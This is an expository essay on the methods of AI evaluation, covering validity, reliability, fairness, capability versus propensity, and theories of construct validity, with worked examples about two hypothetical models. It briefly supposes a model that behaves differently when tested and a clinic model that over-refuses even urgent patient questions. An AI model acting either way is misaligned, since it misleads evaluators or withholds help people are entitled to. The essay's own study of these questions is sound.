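# How to measure what AI systems can do and how safe they are: validity, reliability and fairness in evaluation

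## What an AI evaluation claims, and the steps from score to claim

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how safely it behaves. An evaluator gives the system tasks, grades its output and draws a conclusion, nearly always about a general property such as programming skill or a tendency to refuse harmful requests. Testing specialists call such a property a construct. Evaluators can't observe a construct directly. They see only how one system handled particular tasks, so their conclusion goes beyond what they observed.

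Most evaluations use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Each task or question is called an item, and may be a multiple-choice question in biology, a programming exercise, or an errand on a simulated website that takes forty steps to finish. The scoring rule gives each answer a mark, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the score is usually the average of the marks. Evaluators also need a harness (or scaffold), the software that presents the tasks to a model, gives it tools such as a command line, and collects its answers.

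Whatever the tasks, an evaluation produces a table, which Truong and Koyejo (2025) call the response matrix in *AI Measurement Science*. It has one row for each system, one column for each item, and a mark in each cell. Each row in a quiz is a model, but in a test of agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps, it is a model together with its scaffold, the software around it. The scaffold is included because it helps a good deal in finding a solution and recovering from errors, so part of what looks like the model's ability may come from the scaffold.

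Evaluators also distinguish capability evaluations from safety evaluations. A capability evaluation measures what a system can do when someone sets it up well and directs it to do a task, such as solving equations or breaking into a computer network. A safety evaluation measures how safely the system behaves, for instance whether it refuses to help with a crime or stays within its permissions. The two overlap in practice, since a high score at breaking into networks is relevant to whether the system is safe to release. Some safety work is also quite unlike an exam. In "red-team" testing, people probe a system for weak points as an adversary would. Only some of this testing, such as checking for refusals, can run automatically, and NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government institutes, leaves it out of its guide to automated evaluations.

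AI benchmarks began in the late 1980s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, wanted to know whether the AI projects it funded were making progress. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka's *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), DARPA set narrow problems, published data for building solutions, and graded every entry on data that the entrants had not seen. That works well for learning which method does better on one problem, but people now use scores to support much more consequential conclusions. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) finds that benchmark results inform decisions to release models, purchasing guidelines and public policy debates. Regulators are putting more weight on independent tests before deployment, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.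 Yet consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations are "only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call by NIST, the US standards agency, for comments on a draft guide by March 2026.

### Two models and 200 coding tasks

Suppose a firm has a benchmark of 200 coding tasks. Each task describes a small program in words, and automatic checks run the program the model writes and pass or fail it. Model A solves 160 tasks (80%) and Model B solves 150 (75%). The firm's head of engineering concludes that A is the better programmer and is safe to deploy.

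The response matrix here has two rows and 200 columns. The totals don't show which tasks each model solved, and the number that both A and B solved could be anywhere from 110 to 150.

The engineer's conclusion involves several steps, though it sounds like one. Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, developed a way to identify the steps in such conclusions. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990), he complained that test makers had plenty of advice on how to collect evidence but very little on which evidence to collect, which encouraged them to take whatever was easiest to get. He proposed writing out the reasoning from score to conclusion as an argument, including its assumptions, and then testing the most doubtful assumptions.

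Kane tried this on an algebra test that a college uses to place new students in either calculus or a remedial course. Students at or above a cutoff take calculus. This rule assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test covers the algebra it requires, and that the cutoff is in the right place. It also assumes that the remedial course works, which is easy to miss. If students finish that course no better prepared than they started, the placement system fails for a reason unrelated to the test. Kane thought unstated assumptions like this were the most troublesome, because people don't examine assumptions they haven't noticed.

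In a later and much longer treatment, Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), the steps include four that suit AI evaluations well: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. For the coding benchmark they go like this:

1. Scoring: the checks passed 160 of A's programs and 150 of B's, so A wrote 160 correct programs and B wrote 150.
2. Generalization: so A would solve about 80% of all tasks of this kind, and B about 75%.
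3. Extrapolation: so A would also do better than B at the firm's real programming work.
4. Decision: so the firm should deploy A.

Each "so" needs its own support. Freiesleben and Zezulka, who adapted the scheme to machine learning, borrow Kane's comparison to a bridge, where one failed span can stop the crossing even if the others are sound. The steps can also fail separately in real audits. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) applies the same four steps to AI scores and reports a fail on scoring and a pass on extrapolation.

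### How each step can fail alone

People tend to assume that scoring is correct when a computer does it. Suppose the checks for 15 of the tasks try only one input, and on those tasks A wrote programs that give the right output for that input and nonsense for every other. All of B's 150 passes are genuine. Proper checks would lower A's score from 160 to 145, putting B ahead. The firm has therefore identified the wrong model as the better one, even though the tasks are a fair sample and resemble its work, and deploying the better programmer is a sensible policy.

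Now suppose the marking is perfect. In the generalization step, evaluators use A's average mark of 80% on the 200 items to estimate the average it would get over the whole population of such items. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together are enough to justify this: the items are independent of the models (for example, no developer has trained on them), they are independent random draws from one population, and there are enough of them.

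Suppose that ten of the 200 tasks are the same task in different wordings, all testing one rule about leap years. A applies the rule correctly and passes all ten, while B gets it wrong and fails all ten. Each model solves 150 of the other 190 tasks. A's ten-task lead comes entirely from one rule that happened to be tested ten times, and most of it would probably vanish on a fresh set of tasks. This breaks the second condition, and better grading would not reveal the problem. Even without duplicates, each model's total would vary by several tasks depending on which 200 the benchmark's makers happened to pick. Statisticians express the size of this variation as a standard error.

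Extrapolation is the step from performance on the test to performance in actual use. Kane's algebra students answered separate multiple-choice questions in one sitting, but the college wanted to know whether they could use algebra in the middle of a calculus problem. Similarly, the firm's 200 tasks are self-contained, each with a clear description and an answer of perhaps thirty lines, while its daily work is changing a system of two million lines in response to requests that leave out much of what matters. A may write excellent small programs but keep breaking distant parts of the system, while B, slightly worse at the exercises, makes changes that fit the existing code. A would then be the worse programmer for this firm, even though the scores of 80% and 75% are correct and would hold up on any number of new exercises.

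These two steps are hard to separate. Kane pointed out that test makers hardly ever draw a truly random sample from the tasks they care about, so much of what is called generalization is already extrapolation. A firm that says "tasks of this kind" has to decide how broad a kind it means. If it means short exercises with clear instructions, the second step is fairly safe and the third needs most of the justification. If it means programming in general, the second step needs that justification instead, and a formula that assumes random sampling may give the false impression that the firm has provided it.

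Grant the firm all of that, and the decision can still be wrong. Say that A really does complete 80% of the firm's tasks and B 75%, and that a failure normally costs $100 of an engineer's time. B's failures are all of this ordinary sort. A's are too, except that one task in every hundred ends with A silently corrupting customer records, which costs $10,000 to repair. The average cost of failure per task is then

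- for A: 0.19 × $100 + 0.01 × $10,000 = $119
- for B: 0.25 × $100 = $25

A also completes five more tasks in every hundred, but each of those extra successes would have to be worth $1,880 to the firm to make up the difference. The firm should therefore probably choose B, although A is the better programmer both in the test and on the job. The coding score could not have settled this, because a pass rate gives every failure the same weight.

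The same goes for the word "safe" in the engineer's conclusion. None of the 200 items gave A a chance to leak a password or to write malicious code on request, so the score is no evidence about either. Kane observed of educational tests that a decision also depends on how people value its possible outcomes, including unintended ones. One score can therefore support one use and not another. A score of 80% might be reason enough to let A draft code that an engineer reads before anyone runs it, but giving A write access to the live customer database needs a different kind of evidence.

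### Validity, reliability and fairness

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the claim that someone draws from a score. To validate, for Kane, is to judge how plausible such claims are. It is therefore loose talk to call a benchmark valid and leave it there. Stanford University's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, treats validity as a property of the interpretation that people attach to a test, and one test can have many interpretations. From the same result someone may claim that A passed 160 of these checks, that A solves about four in five such exercises, that A is a better programmer than B, or that A is safe to deploy. The first is hard to dispute. The last has almost nothing behind it. Validity comes in degrees, and further evidence can raise or lower it. (Philosophers of measurement disagree about whether it also requires that the construct exist and cause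 the scores.)

Reliability is the degree to which a score would stay the same if someone repeated the measurement with different runs, items or graders. It matters for language models partly because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. If A solved 160 tasks on Monday and 141 on Tuesday, a lead of ten tasks over B would be very weak evidence that A is better. A score that unstable supports hardly any claim, so a valid interpretation nearly always needs a reasonably reliable score.

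A reliable score can still fail to support the claim. Stanford University describes a coding benchmark whose items all come from a popular tutorial website. Suppose the firm's 200 tasks also came from such a site, and that A's training data included the site and its solutions but B's did not. The firm runs the test five times, and A solves between 159 and 161 tasks every time. Another grader gives the same marks. A also solves about 160 of another 200 exercises from the site, because it has memorized those too. The test does well on every check of reliability. But the difference between A's and B's scores comes from exposure to one website, and A might solve only 120 of 200 exercises that have never been published. Enlarging the test to 2,000 tutorial exercises would pin down A's score to within a point or two, but it still wouldn't measure how well A solves exercises it hasn't seen.

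Evaluators have long given reliability more attention than validity, and Kane relayed some reasons from other measurement researchers. Reliability has rigorous mathematics behind it, and an analyst can calculate it from the test data alone. Validity requires judgement and usually evidence from outside the test data. In the tutorial case, that evidence would come from the training data or a set of unpublished exercises, neither of which is in a table of passes and fails.

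Fairness in an evaluation means that systems equal in the construct have the same chance of the same score, and that the process favours no party. (In AI, the word also describes models that treat different groups of people alike, a property that an evaluator can measure like any other construct.) Suppose A and B program equally well, and the harness accepts code only between two special markers. A's developer trained it to write the markers, but B often leaves them out and loses credit for ten tasks it solved. A would score 160 and B 150, and the firm would mistake a difference in formatting for a difference in skill. A similar gap could open if the firm allowed A three attempts at each task and B only one, or if A's developer had chosen the tasks.

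Both scores in the formatting case may be perfectly repeatable, and each may be a good forecast of how the model would do inside that particular harness. The error lies in comparing them, and how much it matters depends on how the firm plans to use the model. B's ten lost tasks are a real disadvantage if the firm's own software also rejects code without the markers, but if the software accepts code in any form, the scores are no reason to prefer A.

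## Defining the capability or safety property to be measured

Model B wrote ten correct programs but got no credit for them because it left out the markers. This suggests that B can solve those ten tasks, but nobody using it through that harness would have received a working program. "Programming ability" might mean what B achieves under good conditions or what it achieves in one particular set-up, and the firm has to choose between these definitions before it can say what its benchmark measures.

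### What it means to say that a model can do something

Philosophers have long argued about what it means for a person to be able to do something. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply that debate to AI models, particularly language models. Their running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. Testing him on one vase won't show whether he can, since he might guess right. They also imagine a program that ignores its input and prints random pieces of text. It might print the right answer to any question by chance, but nobody would say it is able to answer. An ability therefore requires reliable success over many tasks.

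Kevin may also fail because the room is dark. For a language model, the equivalent of the lighting includes the prompt, the rule for choosing each next word, and any filter on the output. Harding and Sharadin count all of these as background conditions, and use "model" only for the trained function that assigns scores to possible next pieces of text. They suspect that most machine learning practitioners roughly take a model to be able to do a task if it reliably succeeds under some conditions. They think this definition is too generous, because Kevin could succeed by memorizing every vase in the test, or by sorting worn vases from well-kept ones, which in this collection happens to separate the forgeries from the Mings.

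Their own definition adds a clause about trying. Roughly, having a capability means that the model would reliably succeed if it tried. More exactly, there must be some background conditions in which the model's outputs reliably succeed across tasks when they are best explained as attempts at those tasks.

Harding and Sharadin propose to detect "trying", which here implies no will or desire, by changing the input. Suppose a model answers 57 when someone asks for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and should stay the same when the question becomes "what is the sum of 23 and 34?" If the user had first written "Whatever I ask, output 57", the answer would still be correct, but it would remain 57 after the change to 24, so it would not be evidence that the model can add. A model can also try and fail. If it answered 56 to the original question and 57 after the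 change, it would pass the test for trying but get both sums wrong.

An evaluator who follows this account runs many tasks under several sets of conditions, throws out the outputs that weren't attempts, and checks how reliably the rest succeed. If very few outputs remain, the evidence is weak.

Suppose model B is given only a description of each of 200 coding tasks and replies with a paragraph about how a programmer might approach it. It solves none of them. When the prompt also includes two solved examples, B replies with code and solves 150. Two examples are unlikely to have taught B to program. On Harding and Sharadin's account, B wasn't attempting to write programs when it replied with paragraphs, and the run with examples shows how well it does when it makes the attempt. They argue that prompting a model to reason step by step before it answers works differently, by making attempts it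 would have made anyway more likely to succeed. Both kinds of prompt can reveal a capability, because the definition requires only that the model succeed under some conditions.

An evaluator cannot cheat by pasting the finished program into the prompt for B to copy. B's output would stay the same if the evaluator changed the task but left the pasted program alone, so the copies don't count as attempts.

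Light fine-tuning, a small amount of further training, is a harder case. Harding and Sharadin regard the fine-tuned model as, strictly speaking, a different model, so its successes aren't the original's. But if the fine-tuning takes very little computing compared with the original training, they treat success as indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. If B began to return working code after 100 examples of the required format, it could presumably program before. If it had been trained on a million solved exercises, its success would no longer show whether it could program beforehand. There is no sharp line between these cases, though they suggest that the amount of computing needed could measure how hard a capability is to bring out.

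Harding and Sharadin's distinction between a generic ability and an ability in one deployment applies to the missing markers. In their example, a model behind a perfect content filter can still produce the forbidden text, but the model and filter together can't. Similarly, B can solve the ten tasks, but not inside that harness. The firm should decide which of these two abilities it wants to test.

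The account has some gaps. "Reliably" has no fixed threshold, and for a dangerous capability even one success might be a concern. The test for trying requires changing the input without changing the task, but in translation nearly any change to the text changes the task. The account also faces an old philosophical problem, the Lehrer-Chisholm objection. If a developer trained a model so thoroughly that no prompt could get it to attempt hate speech, most people would say that the model had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin point to a repair by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues, which requires that the route to success start from an action practically available to the model. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, disputes Mandelkern's version. For evaluators the objection is still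 hypothetical, as no known training is that thorough. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts the definition.

### Failure is weak evidence, and success can mislead

Under this definition, success is stronger evidence than failure. Reliable, genuine success under one set of conditions is enough to establish a capability, but failure under ten sets doesn't rule it out, because the system might succeed under an eleventh and no evaluator can try every prompt.

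Psychologists faced this problem long before AI evaluators did. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when prompted to show that knowledge. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But when they watch a puppet show, they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. They apparently expected the floating object to fall, and poor control of their hands had hidden this.

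A language model's results can depend on how it is tested. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reports that results differ depending on whether researchers ask a model if a sentence is grammatical or examine the probabilities it assigns to sentences. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in tests of whether a model can track a person's mistaken belief. A model that hasn't been trained to answer questions may fail to reply in the required format but still assign a higher probability to the correct ending of the story than to the wrong one.

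A failure can be strong evidence that a model lacks a capability once the evaluator has ruled out other explanations. Firestone's example is Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee whom researchers raised among people and taught sign language, in case only the shape of their throats kept chimpanzees from speaking. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it much more plausible that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that a failure shows a capacity is missing only if no equally good explanation is compatible with having it. A single failed run is therefore a poor reason to call a model incapable of something dangerous. If B still fails a task after the firm has added examples, allowed more time and dropped the markers, inability starts to look like the best explanation.

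A system can also do well on a test without having the capability the test is meant to measure, as Kevin's memorized vases suggest. Harding and Sharadin describe two real cases. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers found that three shortcuts could explain most of its success, such as saying "yes" whenever the two sentences shared enough words. BERT did worse on new examples where the shortcuts gave wrong answers. In the other case, researchers testing GPT-4 on cause and effect found that it had memorized most of the dataset.

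*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) compares the two kinds of error to a student who passes by cheating and one who knows the material but fails from nerves. It argues that language model researchers nearly always look for the first kind and hardly ever for the second. In the coding example, I think 150 passes on tasks that B can't have seen, with checks that shortcuts don't satisfy, are strong evidence that B can program, whereas 150 passes on published exercises may be weaker evidence than a well-investigated failure.

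### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A propensity is what a system tends to do, not what it can do. Developers often train a model on people's preferences between its answers, partly to stop it from producing things like hate speech. Harding and Sharadin argue that this changes how often the model tries to produce such content but mostly leaves the ability in place, since a clever prompt or a little fine-tuning brings the behavior back. They therefore recommend reporting a model's propensity to try as well as its ability when the question is how it will behave in practice.

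Suppose the firm wants to know whether A is "safe with passwords". It might be asking whether A could extract a password from its systems if an attacker directed it to. This is a capability, so the evaluator should use the strongest prompts and tools available. Or the firm might be asking how often A reveals passwords in ordinary work. That is a propensity, and the evaluator should test it under ordinary conditions, which is difficult if A behaves differently when it is being tested. A low rate in ordinary work would be very weak evidence about what A could do for an attacker.

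Measuring propensities also requires different mathematics. In the standard statistical models of testing, more capability never lowers performance, but an AI system can have too much or too little of a propensity. Refusing too few requests helps criminals, while refusing too many turns away people with harmless questions. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) builds a statistical model around this idea.

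They start from a common formula for capabilities, in which the probability of passing an item is

P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a controls how sharply the probability rises. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when ability matches difficulty. For a propensity, θ is instead a position on a scale, for example from reckless to cautious. Each item has a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and success is likely between them:

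P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

The first curve lowers the probability when the propensity is too low, and the second lowers it when the propensity is too high. The factor A, together with an adjustment that steepens the slope a when the band is narrow, brings the peak to exactly 1 and keeps the probability near 0.5 at the two limits. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the second curve drops out, leaving the capability formula.

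One of their items offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The average payouts are $10, $15 and $5, so the 50% chance is the best choice. A very reckless model takes the 1% chance, and even a slightly cautious one takes the $10. The band for this item runs from −3 to 1, where higher numbers mean more caution. With a = 1 before the adjustment, the formula gives a model at −1 a 100% chance of choosing correctly. The chance falls to about 90% at 0, 54% at 1 and 4% at 3.

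The width of the band depends on the stakes. Suppose a model has to pick whichever of two pots holds more money, but it prefers red. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red will make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference will.

For the experiments, the researchers wrote scales from −3 to +3 for four propensities: preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and "ultracrepidarianism", the tendency to answer beyond what one knows. Another language model, GPT-4.1, used these scales to mark the band for each item. Each propensity had about 250 items, which were easy so that failures would come from the propensity and not from lack of skill. Twelve models answered the items without any special instruction and then under seven instructions that ranged from extreme bias in one direction to extreme bias in the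 other. The researchers then calculated the value of θ that made each set of passes and fails most likely.

The estimates mostly followed the instructions, with a correlation of at least 0.9 between the instructed and measured levels in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. For introversion, only four of the twelve models reached 0.9, and one was at 0.12. Without instructions, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 on risk, close to the reckless end. The correlations show that the scale responds to instructions, as it should, but they are weaker evidence about natural tendencies, because a model that obeys "be reckless" is also demonstrating its ability to follow instructions. When Llama 3.2 stayed on the prudent side despite instructions to overreach, the researchers couldn't tell whether it was resisting the instructions or failing to follow them.

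They also tested whether propensities help predict which questions a model will get right. Half of the 360 questions had no answer in the accompanying text, so a model inclined to overreach would get those wrong. One predictor used only ratings of how much each question demanded of 18 capabilities, including attention and reasoning (Cambridge Judge Business School, *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*). Another also used the question's rating for ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to overreach. The researchers scored each predictor by how often it would rank a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. For models given a neutral instruction, adding the ultracrepidarianism rating raised the average score from 0.673 to 0.689.

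On six existing benchmarks not designed around a propensity, adding propensity ratings made no detectable difference when the predictor had trained on other questions from the same benchmarks (a gain of 0.0015). There was a small but real gain of 0.019 when the predictor was tested on a benchmark it hadn't trained on, and ten of the twelve models showed a gain. This is evidence about the ratings of the questions more than about the estimates of θ, since the predictors used the ratings. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the work to further propensities.

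### From a vague concept to a number

None of these formal methods settles what a word like "harmful" or "reasoning" should cover. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) describes a workshop where organizers asked researchers to walk to different parts of a room to show how much they agreed with statements about AI. The organizers found almost no consensus on how to define "reasoning".

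Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that AI evaluators should borrow a procedure from political scientists, who have had to measure disputed things like democracy for decades. It has four levels, the first of which is the background concept, or everything people mean by a word. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, which states what an observer would look for and how the observations combine. The instrument is the means of observing, such as instructions for graders, and the measurements are the numbers it produces. Wallach and colleagues think AI researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. In two well-known benchmarks for stereotyping, for example, paid online workers had to rely on their own ideas of what a stereotype is, and could disagree about whether a true generalization counts as one.

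Suppose a clinic wants a model to answer patients' questions online and asks which of A and B gives less harmful advice. The background concept is broad. It might include a dangerous dose, a false reassurance, a missing warning, or advice that is fine for the patient and bad for somebody else. Here are two ways to narrow it down:

- Recommendation definition: a reply is harmful if it recommends something that a competent doctor would expect to injure the patient.
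- Reliance definition: a reply is harmful if a patient who relied on it alone would probably come to more harm than with standard medical advice. This covers dangerous recommendations, and also replies that fail to send someone with an emergency to hospital.

Both are defensible. For the instrument, the clinic collects 500 patient questions, 100 of them about emergencies. Two doctors grade every reply using written guidelines with examples, and a third settles disagreements. A answers nearly everything, while B is cautious and often declines to answer, even when the patient needs an ambulance. The results below are invented, and no reply is counted in both of the first two rows.

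| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with a dangerous recommendation | 20 | 5 |
| Replies that omit urgent instructions | 12 | 44 |
| Harmful under the recommendation definition | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Harmful under the reliance definition | 6.4% | 9.8% |

B is safer than A under the recommendation definition but less safe under the reliance definition. The rankings would still differ even if the doctors graded perfectly and the clinic collected 50,000 questions.

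Wallach and colleagues separate the levels partly so that people can argue about each in its own terms. A patient can object that the recommendation definition ignores missing warnings without knowing anything about statistics or software, because the objection is to the concept. If the doctors keep overlooking dangerous doses that the guidelines tell them to mark, the instrument needs work, but the definition may be fine. In practice, a problem at one level sometimes requires a change at another. If doctors can't agree on what a patient would "probably" suffer, for example, the clinic may have to rewrite the reliance definition in terms they can apply.

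The measurements also depend on which questions the clinic collects. Suppose only 25 of the 500 concern emergencies, the models omit urgent instructions at the same rate as before, and the number of dangerous recommendations stays the same. Under the reliance definition, A would then have 23 harmful replies and B 16, so B would now be safer under both definitions. The clinic therefore has to specify whose questions the evaluation should represent as well as what counts as harm.

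The right definition depends on how the clinic uses the replies. If a nurse reads each one and contacts any patient who seems to need urgent care, B's omissions do little harm and the recommendation definition may be good enough. If patients act on the replies alone, the clinic needs the reliance definition.

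## What makes a measurement valid: three accounts and how to argue from them

The clinic can check its grading by having more doctors read the replies. Reasoning is harder to measure. Suppose a model solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school pupils, and its developer announces that it reasons well. Nobody has a trusted record of how well the model reasons to compare the 75% with.

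Early testers mostly avoided this difficulty. According to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, by the 1920s they called a test valid for whatever outcome it estimated accurately. An employer can check a test of manual skill this way by comparing applicants' scores with their later work, without any theory of manual skill. But psychologists also wanted to measure things like anxiety and intelligence, which have no single right outcome to check against. They have since developed three main accounts of what makes such a measurement valid.

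### A network of laws

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test, X, whose scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together in an exact straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.) If a psychologist only wants to predict sweating, that correlation is enough. If she claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students also hate to fail. Other results in the example support her claim. X also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety explains this pattern much better than ambition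 does.

Cronbach and Meehl hold that a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs, which together form a "nomological network". Some of these laws connect constructs with each other, but at least some must connect them with things people can observe, such as sweating, or nobody could test the network. The laws can be statistical, and the construct can start out vague. For example, people first judged temperature by touch, and the thermometer had to agree roughly with touch before anyone would trust it. Its readings then proved much more regular (a given material melts at nearly the same reading every time), and people now trust the thermometer when the two disagree.

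To defend "this model reasons well" on this account, the developer would have to write down what else should be true of a model that reasons well, then test those predictions. Such a model should presumably also do well at logic puzzles and planning, and its score shouldn't depend much on how many obscure facts it can recall. Successful predictions about very different things are better evidence than several about similar things. A failed prediction is ambiguous because the test may not measure reasoning, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or someone may have run the experiment badly.

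Validity is a matter of degree, and an evaluator can sometimes put rough limits on it. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a creativity test that correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, at least 0.40² = 16% of the reliable variation in scores is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, a tentative lower limit for the share due to creativity is 0.60² = 36%, which would put that share between 36% and 84%.

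### The interpretation and use of a score

Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". Messick later built his account of validity on this idea, at length in 1989 and again in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1994). His account covers both the interpretation of scores and the actions people base on them. Kane's argument from scoring to decision belongs to the same tradition, which philosophers call the inferential account.

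On this account, the developer's announcement is too vague to validate. "Reasons well" could mean that the model would solve other contest problems, or that a hospital could trust it to weigh a diagnosis. The second claim needs far more support.

Messick named two threats to any such conclusion. Construct underrepresentation means the test leaves out important parts of the construct. A reasoning test made up of Olympiad problems, for example, leaves out the reasoning people often do from incomplete evidence, because the problems give all the necessary information. Construct-irrelevant variance means something other than the construct changes the scores. It can lower them, as when difficult prose in a test of subject knowledge penalizes poor readers, or raise them, as when some pupils already know the passage in a reading test. What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct. Skill at explaining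 mathematics might be irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but US mathematics teachers' standards include it in "mathematical power".

Messick also thought that validation should cover the consequences of using a test, a view that is still controversial. Suppose a university uses the Olympiad score to justify letting the model grade students' proofs, and many students get the wrong marks. If that happens because the test didn't include finding errors in other people's proofs, the harm comes from a gap in the measurement and counts against this use of the score. If the model grades accurately but the graduate students who used to do the grading lose income, Messick would call that a problem of social policy.

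### A cause of the scores

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed a simpler account in *The Concept of Validity*. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A thermometer meets both conditions, because temperature exists and changes in it move the mercury. They think validation research should study how the attribute affects the scores rather than how it relates to other attributes.

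This would require the developer to provide quite different evidence. The developer would have to show that the model has something that deserves to be called reasoning ability, and that this produces the 15 correct answers. Suppose researchers found the mechanism that carries a conclusion from one step of an argument to the next. If weakening it lowered the Olympiad score but left the model's recall of facts unchanged, that would be good causal evidence. A long list of correlations with other tests would not be enough, even if every one came out as predicted.

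### Freiesleben's case for the network account

Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that the network account suits language models best. He objects to the causal account because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an inner attribute, rather than behave in ways that resemble human reasoning. He objects to the inferential account because it requires evaluators to justify their conclusions but gives them little help in working out what reasoning is. A network, he argues, gives the word "reasoning" a meaning without assuming anything about what exists inside the model.

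He would start from a network that psychologists have already built for people, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. It has three levels. Narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or judging a syllogism, make up broad abilities such as reasoning. The broad abilities correlate with one another, and a general factor called *g* at the top represents what they share. Freiesleben recommends four steps:

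1. Write down the network before building any test. In his illustration, reasoning should rise with working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and be independent of emotional intelligence.
2. Build a benchmark for each task. Check that its items represent the task, that it agrees with other benchmarks for the same task, and that it predicts any real-world outcome for which it will stand in.
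3. Define the reasoning score as a weighted average of the task scores, calculate it for many models, and compare the correlations with those the network predicts.
4. Where they conflict, revise the benchmarks or the network.

The 20 Olympiad problems would contribute to one or two tasks in such a scheme, so the developer would be far from having a score for reasoning. When predictions fail, Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because machine learning researchers have only recently begun to validate them carefully. Researchers can also revise the network, but this changes what "reasoning" means, so two teams with different networks are, strictly speaking, measuring different things.

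Defenders of the causal account can reply that interpretability researchers, who look for the parts of a model that produce its behavior, may yet find a mechanism for reasoning. Freiesleben answers that they have mostly explained narrow things, like how a model handles addition or facts about the location of Paris. That is a good reason to think nobody has yet met the causal standard for reasoning, but it doesn't show that the standard is wrong. One could conclude instead that evaluators shouldn't claim to measure reasoning yet. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, because words like "reasoning" help people describe and predict what models do. But people used "hot" and "cold" to make predictions before they had thermometers, so a word can be useful before anyone has a valid measure of what it names.

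A more serious worry is that the correlations could match the theory's predictions for the wrong reason. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) notes that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and that this might only reflect how much computing went into their training. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory also predicts that abilities rise together, so evaluators could find the predicted pattern among models whose abilities are organized nothing like a person's.

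Riskier predictions would help. Suppose researchers train two copies of a model with the same amount of compute, but give one extra practice at proofs in place of some other text. If the practice improves reasoning in general, that copy should also get better at planning, but not at recalling facts. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers can intervene on models in ways that psychologists can't with people. Such experiments provide some of the causal evidence that correlations lack, and they don't require a complete understanding of how the model works internally.

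The inferential account is easier to reconcile with Freiesleben's proposal. He acknowledges that Kane thought conclusions about theoretical constructs typically need a network, and he expects evaluators to borrow more from Kane and Messick when they turn to the legal and ethical uses of scores. Evaluators could use the network to define reasoning and an argument like Kane's to establish whether a hospital can rely on a reasoning score. The remaining disagreement is mainly about which to work on first. When the claim is about reasoning as such, I think Freiesleben is right to begin with what "reasoning" means, because researchers disagree so widely about it.

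Building the network may be the hard part. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. Freiesleben is more hopeful about language models, because running another benchmark on the same model is much easier than bringing the same people back for another test. Researchers still have to supply the theory, though, and there may be less independent data than the number of models suggests. Sühr and colleagues mention a public leaderboard with about 4,500 models, many of which derive from very few original ones. A correlation across all of them could rest on a handful of independent cases.

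### Whether human tests can measure AI

Sühr and colleagues argue more broadly that a human test may not measure the same thing in a language model. They compare giving a model such a test to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean the robot had died. Psychologists choose and score test items by studying how a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, answers them, and language models don't belong to that population. The construct may not apply to language models either, since psychologists define personality partly through differences in how people think and feel.

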